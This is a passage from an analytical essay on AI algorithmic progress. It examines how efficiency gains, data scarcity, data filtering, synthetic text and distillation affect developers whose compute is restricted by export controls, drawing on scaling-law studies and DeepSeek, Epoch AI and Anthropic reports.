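These gains do not multiply. Multiplying them together with the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the same loss. For four changes made to Transformers since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part may do more harm in a modern model than in the model it came from. Forecasters who multiply gains from separate papers will therefore overstate progress. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain at this small scale was 76-fold.

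The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with scale. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, C^(−0.089) for a Transformer with 2017-style components and C^(−0.093) for a modern one. The last two exponents are so close that the advantage of the newer components would only about double over six orders of magnitude of compute. By contrast, the modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 times at 2.5, and the fitted curves put it at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017.

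The move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's also brought a growing gain, although it changed no component of the model. The two rules recommend similar models at small budgets and increasingly different ones at large budgets. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. They took 1.3 × 10²² as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 and extrapolated everything to that point:

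| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Assumed constant |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The two growing gains make up 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms, which allow the factors to be added. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and may come from better data, tokenizers, small improvements nobody tested or errors in the exponents.

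No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the largest Transformer run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the total depends on an extrapolation of about 65,000-fold. If the curves are fixed at 10¹⁶ operations and the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficients are fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. In all these cases, the two growing gains account for most of the total, so their share is more trustworthy than the total.

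Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap between them. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts. The gain of 3.7 assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models. It also relies on Hoffmann's original constants, which contain errors.

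### Efficient compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that large developers have gained more from this progress than small ones. Both claims need care, because whether the measured gain grows depends on the older method used for comparison. For example, the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever larger compute budgets grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

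The same choice changes how large the effect of a restriction appears. Measured in LSTM compute, a tenfold cut sets a developer of modern Transformers back by a factor of about 24: 10 from the lost operations and 2.4 from the smaller gain. Measured in Transformer compute, the factor is 10. Reducible loss rises by about a quarter either way. If a rival also uses Transformers, the restricted developer is behind by a factor of 10 rather than 24.

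The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers depended on scale, because the switch made compute more valuable. A tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss of an LSTM by 17 per cent and that of a modern Transformer by 24 per cent. Exponents fitted to Transformers already include this effect, so a forecaster who adds a further penalty for lost efficiency will count it twice. Assuming that a developer with a frozen budget will keep gaining 63 per cent a year is the opposite mistake, since that growth came from rising budgets and would stop if they stopped rising.

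*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of images correctly halved about every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months. A restricted developer would see very different rates of progress depending on whether it aimed at an older level of performance or at the frontier.

Progress at a modest target can still be fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This figure measures training time rather than operations, and the period ends three years after Gundlach's, but a gain of that size at a fixed target is hard to reconcile with the idea that only frontier developers benefit. Most of this evidence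 also concerns loss rather than capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from capability scores, but its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute to test whether that progress depends on scale.

### Gains that shrink

Some gains may be larger for small developers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides past improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Based on published results, it classes the Transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and mixture-of-experts designs (7- to 11-fold) as compute-dependent. The improvements it classes as compute-independent each gave less than a twofold gain.

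They then tested several improvements on two small language models, training each for 50,000 steps and counting how many steps it took to reach the loss of an unimproved model:

| Improvement | Their classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
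| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster attention code) | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results only weakly support the classification, though Sanderson and colleagues cite them in its favor. The supposedly compute-independent gains fell sharply when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent methods never beat the unimproved model on this measure, so the experiment did not show the large-scale benefit that defines them. The paper's figures for the larger model also contain an error. Both methods reached a lower loss than the unimproved model within the 50,000 steps, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1.

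Two model sizes and short training runs are not enough to establish a trend, but the falling gains resemble the Muon optimizer's shrinking advantage in one of the studies discussed earlier. If many improvements behave this way, a restricted developer benefits more from them when its runs get smaller, which slightly reduces its disadvantage.

### The compute behind discoveries

Restricting compute may affect how quickly developers find new methods, as well as how well existing ones work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A team limited to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2022, could have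 developed about half of them. Nine innovations took almost no operations because they only rearranged existing calculations, though testing some of these required many chips.

Training the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. This weakens the argument that developers need enormous runs to recognise a method whose gain grows with scale. Gundlach estimates that the Transformer already had a 77-fold advantage at the compute levels of 2017, so developers could notice it without a frontier run. Future methods may be harder to spot, especially if they perform worse than current ones until runs become very large.

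Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The data do not fully support the second conclusion. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, most of the later work that checks whether an idea still works at scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. It also gives a minor change to a training recipe the same weight as the Transformer. Compute requirements are rising too. Among innovations that used a measurable number of operations, the total grew 2.5-fold a year, which would put the median at 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if the trend continued.

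Company spending suggests that the hidden experiments are large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, together with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They divided the estimated cost of the training runs behind released models by all spending on compute for research and development:

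| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, but it gives no sign that followers can skip most of the experimentation.

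The large share for experiments gives a developer some protection at first. If Z.ai's budget halved, it could keep its final runs unchanged by cutting everything else by 57 per cent. Its released models would show no effect of the restriction for a while, even as the search for better methods slowed. A tenfold cut would make this impossible, because the entire remaining budget would be smaller than what the final runs used before.

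How much the search slows depends on whether other inputs can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment compute as one input to algorithmic progress, alongside human researchers and the AI systems that assist them. If these inputs are strong complements, a company with restricted compute gains little by hiring more researchers, because they would be waiting for chips. If researchers can instead replace large experiments with better theory or smaller tests, the company can keep much of its rate of discovery.

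### Scarcity and the asymmetry test

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that became more efficient because compute was scarce. Training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s and performed about the same or worse. DeepSeek combined a mixture-of-experts design with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory. Its chief executive has said that the company's problem is the bans on advanced chips, not money.

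The elevenfold difference in chip-hours overstates the gain from these designs, because the two models also differed in data, hardware and other respects. In a cleaner comparison, an earlier DeepSeek model matched a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 40 per cent of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. It is hard to show that scarcity caused even this gain. Researchers at Google, who had plenty of chips, had already built large mixture-of-experts language models. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and that share is probably inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

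There is a plausible mechanism, though. Developers short of compute have more to gain from a risky method that might save a lot of it, while a company about to start an enormous run has good reason to stick with a proven recipe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts this argument but adds a condition. An efficiency gain closes a gap between two developers only if it helps the one with less compute more. In symbols, the gap in effective compute is

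(C_rich / C_poor) × (M_rich / M_poor)

where M is the efficiency of each developer's methods. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, M doubles on both sides and a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms or copied ones pass this test. Compute-rich companies can run more experiments, pay researchers more and benefit most from methods whose gains grow with scale. Companies can copy each other quickly, and several followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But richer companies can copy too, for example from DeepSeek's published designs. Epoch AI makes an exception for distillation, which it expects to narrow the gap several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It acknowledges that these are informed judgements based on limited evidence.

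The test also applies only to policies that aim to keep one developer behind another. Other restrictions aim to keep a capability out of everyone's reach, for instance by capping the size of every training run. Efficiency gains count in full against these restrictions, even when they help all developers equally. If methods at the capped scale really doubled in efficiency every eight months, they would offset a tenfold cut in compute in about 27 months, whoever found them.

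### What a restricted developer keeps and loses

A developer under a chip restriction keeps the methods it already knows, including Transformers with their scaling exponent, the better rule for dividing compute, and the newer components. It can also continue to adopt whatever others publish. The restriction mostly limits future gains. The developer cannot get the additional gains that come from applying these methods to ever larger runs, and it may have no use for a new method that helps only above its compute budget. It will also run fewer experiments, unless it takes the compute from its final training runs.

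A developer whose compute is cut tenfold relative to its rivals would need methods ten times as efficient as theirs to make up the difference. The newer Transformer components and mixture-of-experts designs in Gundlach's reconstruction together give a 2.6-fold efficiency gain, and nearly everyone can use them. A private discovery of the same size would narrow the gap to about fourfold until rivals copied it. Better data could narrow it further, but rivals with more compute can improve their data too.

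In the earlier worked example, g is the link between compute and efficiency. Fewer experiments would raise g, but g would fall if developers searched harder for savings or if gains were larger in small runs. None of these studies followed the same developers before and after a restriction, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

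## How do limits on data change what extra compute buys?

The standard advice for a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and tokens together, which assumes that more text is always available. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 per cent. At that pace, the compute-optimal number of training tokens doubles every year. A developer that runs short of text can reuse what it has, train a larger model on it or look for better text. The developer with the most compute runs short first, so a shortage of text can narrow its lead over a rival whose compute is restricted, even if neither improves its methods.

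### Reusing text

Hoffmann's formula treats reused data as new, because D counts every token the model processes. The tenth pass over a book therefore counts as much as the first. The formula also implies that loss always falls as N or D grows. But models that see the same text too often start to memorise it, and their loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed the correction that most later work starts from. They trained about 400 models and replaced D with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

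D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates R\*, a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, at about 15. At that rate, four passes (epochs) over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. A developer who needs a few times more text than they have therefore loses very little by reusing it.

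With this formula, loss levels off but never rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it badly underestimates the loss of runs that overfit, such as those with 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

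The penalty for repeating text grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text. Among the runs that reused text, a formula with this penalty explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula.

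In a more flexible version, the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from 8 passes to 16 lowers the data term by about 0.15 nats but raises the penalty by about 0.35, so doubling the compute makes the model worse. The best number of passes for this model is about eight.

Whether extra compute helps can depend on how the developer uses it. With 500 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues doubled the compute budget from 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, using each formula in turn to set the model size and number of passes over the data. With Hoffmann's formula, which gave 10 passes at the larger budget, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) worsened from 18.95 to 20.44. It improved from 18.48 to 17.73 with their own formula, which gave a model three times as large and three passes.

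Muennighoff's team had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that advice to constants borrowed from Hoffmann's runs, which explained only 71 per cent of the variation even among Muennighoff's single-pass runs. Constants refitted to Muennighoff's own runs explained 99 per cent and favoured larger models. This explanation is good but may be incomplete, because Muennighoff's team had tested its advice at 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 300 times the compute of any of Lovelace's runs, and the smaller model did better.

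### Getting more from a fixed supply

The point at which extra compute stops helping depends heavily on the training recipe. One important setting is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. Developers usually set it to 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to 1.0, the overfitting coefficient P fell by about 70 per cent. For the 250-million-parameter model, their formula then puts the best number of passes at about 13 instead of 8.

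Stronger weight decay makes a single pass over fresh text less effective. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts that the stronger setting improves results only above about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the stronger setting cut perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They first tuned the number of passes and the model size in the usual way, and found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned weight decay, which ended up about 30 times stronger than usual for the largest models, loss kept falling with size up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest they trained. They then tried ensembles, in which several separately trained models average their predictions. To estimate the best possible loss, they extended the fitted curves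 to infinitely large models and infinitely many members:

| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Best loss | Text the usual recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, tuned | 3.75 | 1× |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29× |
| Ensembles, unlimited size and number | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17× |

The gains don't depend entirely on extrapolation. The best single model actually trained was worth having 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five was worth having 3.75 times as much. Repeating the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes. If that holds for larger datasets, the improvements change the coefficient but not the exponent, as most improvements in ordinary pretraining seem to do. But this is weak evidence about datasets thousands of times larger, because it comes from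 only four dataset sizes and the loss for each is itself an extrapolation.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, seem to contradict the finding that larger models keep helping. Their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and T is the total number of tokens processed. The three parts of h represent insufficient model size, insufficient training, and overfitting. Unlimited compute can remove only the second part. As the model grows, the first part shrinks and the third increases, so for any fixed supply of text, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond some model size.

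Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine collections of training runs. They used some runs to predict the others, which were either those with the most compute or those with the most data. The formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. But Bryant and Liu assume a fixed recipe, including fixed weight decay, while Kim and colleagues retuned weight decay for every model size. The best model size therefore depends partly on the recipe, and a better recipe can increase it.

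Random masking, which hides some of the input tokens during training, also reduces overfitting. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, gained more from repeated text than ordinary language models did. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this advantage with 100 million tokens, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model, so most of the apparent advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline.

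Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on both the original text and a masked copy. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires a second pass through the network for each batch, so it makes sense only for a developer with compute to spare.

In the most recent of these studies, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) combined tuning with ensembles. They found that with 100 million unique tokens, Lovelace's recipe stops improving somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, after which more compute raises the loss. They fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and the learning rate as the model, the text and the number of passes change, and a formula for how many ensemble members to train. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations,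 compared with 3.35 for Lovelace's, and was still improving at 10²⁰, where the loss was below 3.20. Tuning without ensembles only delayed the point at which loss began to rise.

These methods use a lot of compute for the amount of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Kim's tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters took about 1,100 times as much. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second ensemble member is worth training once compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens available. For 100 million tokens, this threshold is about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. If the rule held for ten trillion tokens, the threshold would still be over 2,000 times the compute of such a pass. These methods therefore mainly help developers who have far more compute than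 a single pass over their text requires, and a compute restriction makes them less useful.

Repeating training data may do more harm to some model designs that save compute. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, reports from practical experience that going beyond about two passes over the data hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. A developer who adopts a mixture-of-experts design to save chips may therefore need more fresh text.

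### A tenfold cut when text is scarce

Under equal scaling, the best model size and the best token count both grow as the square root of compute. A tenfold cut in compute therefore divides the best token count by √10, about 3.2. Suppose there are ten trillion tokens of good text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would use all of it once, while one with 3 × 10²⁶ would want 32 trillion tokens and have to reuse some.

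To see what this does to the gap between them, suppose that the two developers have the same methods and the same text, and that α and β are both 1/3. Set the restricted developer's reducible loss with unlimited text at 1, half of it from each penalty. Each developer then chooses its best model size and number of passes, using Muennighoff's formula with R\* at 15:

| Unique text available | Passes (restricted, unrestricted) | Reducible loss (restricted, unrestricted) | Gap | Compute ratio the losses suggest |
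|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.68 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Enough for one pass by the restricted developer | 1, 2.8 | 1.00, 0.69 | 0.31 | 9.6 |
| The same, but neither reuses text | 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.73 | 0.27 | 6.5 |
| A tenth as much | 7.5, 16 | 1.04, 0.76 | 0.27 | 6.3 |

The last column shows how far apart the developers' compute would appear to an analyst who used the loss curve for unlimited text. In the last row, the unrestricted developer has ten times the compute, but its lead in loss is only what a 6.3-fold advantage would produce with unlimited text. The analyst might conclude that the restricted developer's methods had become 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's, although the methods are identical. In the earlier worked example, this would look like a fall in g.

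The second row shows that this explanation has limits. Reusing text a few times barely changes the gap, because early repeats are almost as good as fresh text. The gap narrows noticeably only if the unrestricted developer repeats its text many times, or puts all its extra compute into parameters without repeating any text. Overfitting would narrow it further. Better regularisation and ensembles would widen it again, because they help most when a developer makes many passes over the text.

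Read as a forecast, the same example implies that the measured gap will shrink if text becomes scarcer while both developers' compute grows tenfold, even though the restriction is as tight as before. Anyone using loss to judge whether an export control is working would then need to know how often each developer had reused its text.

### Better text

Models learn more per token from some text than from other text, so better data can also save compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel and Han published in September 2026, compares this saving with the one from better models. It pairs public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes range from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, an open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from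 Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out useful pages.

Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would be unfair to models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The product of these factors is 44, but replacing both the 2019 text and the 2019 recipe improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains from individual components in Gundlach's experiments didn't multiply either.

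*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) had already proposed this idea, contrasting Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most measured software progress comes from better data. But neither these articles nor the new experiment shows that data explains the part of the efficiency gain that Gundlach's reconstruction left unaccounted for. Fogelson, a coauthor of the reconstruction, has written that the paper doesn't claim that data must explain the rest.

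Data may matter less at the frontier than in small models. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and benefit most from carefully chosen text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many model improvements also help keep very large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. One reader objected that the comparison should have used perplexity on generated text, the more common way to compare pretrained models. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are in ordinary English prose. Coding tests might have reversed the order.

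When text is limited, filtering favours developers with less compute. A strict filter leaves fewer tokens, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat them more often. A developer with a tenth of the compute needs about 3.2 times fewer tokens, so it can keep only the best third of a collection and make the same number of passes as a rival that keeps everything. Frontier developers often need more text than the balanced rule implies. Dwarkesh Podcast puts some of their models at up to 100 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, which requires ten times as many tokens for the same training compute.

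This could produce a real efficiency advantage for restricted developers, unlike the illusory one in the worked example. It is also fairly easy to share, since anyone can download a public collection. The advantage's size at the frontier is unknown because the experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ operations.

### The compute cost of filtering and synthetic text

Producing better text takes some compute, which we can estimate roughly from the earlier count of operations. A filter with n parameters needs about 2n operations to score a token, so if it keeps one token in ten, it uses about 20n operations for each token it keeps. Training a model with N parameters on that token takes about 6N. A filter a thousandth of the model's size therefore adds only about 0.3 per cent to the compute for a single training pass, but one a tenth of its size adds about a third. The developer filters the text only once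 and can use it to train many models.

Finding a good filter may take more compute than running it, because the developer has to train models on different selections of text and compare them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by running such tests. Such automation would speed up progress on data, but only for developers with enough compute for the experiments.

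Synthetic text, which a model writes, takes more compute. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the generating model. If the generator is the same size as the model being trained, generation adds about a third to the compute for a single training pass. If the generator is ten times as large, generation takes about 20 operations per token for each parameter of the model being trained, more than three times as much as the training itself.

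Kim and colleagues show that synthetic text can be useful even when it draws on no new human writing. They trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens, had the ensemble generate text, and trained one new model of the same size on the original and generated text. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over a single model. Even when the generator was one model of the same size, the new model beat it. Nobody has yet shown how far this works with trillions of tokens, where each improvement in the generator also takes far more compute. A developer short of compute would use less of it by training on text that someone else's larger model had already written.

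## How much capability can a model gain from a stronger model's compute?

How much a student model gains from distillation depends on the teacher's quality and on what the teacher's owner lets others see. A count of the student's training operations includes neither, so comparing models by compute can be misleading.

### Two kinds of teaching

In ordinary pretraining, the training algorithm compares the model's predicted probabilities with the one token that comes next in the text. If the text continues "she poured a cup of" with "tea", the algorithm raises the probability of "tea" and lowers that of every other token, including "coffee".

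In the original form of distillation, the teacher reads the same text, and its probabilities replace the single correct token. The student's loss at each position is

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4, the student learns from this one position that both are likely. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

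This method requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. In practice, the developer usually needs a copy of the teacher to get them, because companies that sell access to a model mostly return only text. A developer without a copy can instead have the teacher write answers and train the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Epoch AI notes that calling this "distillation" stretches the term's original meaning, but the policy debate is mostly about this kind.

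For any given context, a token that the teacher writes is a random sample from p, so the ordinary loss on many such samples averages out to the loss above. Each sample carries less information than the full list of probabilities, but the developer can choose the questions, and a reasoning model may write out solution steps that ordinary web text often omits.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much a student learns from a teacher's full probabilities during pretraining. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted this formula for the student's loss on real text:

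L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the runs, and α and β have different values here than in Hoffmann's formula.

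The last bracket is the familiar penalty for a small model or too little text. As it shrinks to zero, the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factors in front of it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point, the product of these factors and the bracket grows faster than L_T falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. This effect is called the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

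The formula's errors are about 1 per cent or less, even when it extrapolates from weaker models to stronger ones. But it can't describe the runs in which some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers, because it always puts the student's loss above L_T.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs the developer counts. With the usual approximation of 2N operations to run a model on one token, the total is

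C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count because the approximation is poor for small models.

As an illustration, take a student with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, and a teacher ten times as large that trained on ten times as much text:

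| Costs counted | Operations | Does distillation beat ordinary training of a model the same size? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.7 × 10²¹ | Yes, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| Also running the teacher | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| Also training the teacher | 8.0 × 10²³ | No |

Training the teacher accounts for 96 per cent of the total compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who must train a teacher for just one student always gets a better result by using the compute for ordinary training instead. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching many students. Even then, ordinary training matches it once the student has enough text and compute.

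A chip restriction changes which teachers exist and who can use them, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would change how a student learns from a given teacher. The experiments measured the student's loss after training on the teacher's full probabilities, so they don't show how much a model gains on useful tasks from training on a rival's written answers.

### What the students of DeepSeek-R1 kept

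DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, provides better evidence on written answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the students that started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
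| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, and MATH consists of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The smallest student's score was 86 per cent of the teacher's on MATH but only 36 per cent of the teacher's on AIME, and its GPQA score was 9 points above guessing.

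Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the student was already a strong model. The teacher's text replaced much of the student's post-training but none of its pretraining. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. If this model was trained on all of them, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as the estimate for R1.

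Epoch AI compared the distilled models with others that reach the same scores. The others needed several times as much pretraining compute to match them on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. This difference between the tests is a reason not to treat either figure as the general saving from distillation. Epoch AI has only indirect evidence about savings on broader abilities. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time.

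From this, Epoch AI infers that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad set of skills. But using fewer tokens and using fewer parameters are different savings, and neither converts easily into training compute. Small distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts than their scores on reasoning tests suggest. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

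Epoch AI also expects developers to need their own reinforcement learning, in which the student model improves by trial and error. A teacher's finished solution shows one way to solve a problem, but the student still has to learn to recover from its own mistakes in tasks with many steps.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies have accused Chinese developers of obtaining such answers at scale without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a rough idea of the amount of text:

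| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens | Compared with R1's 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |

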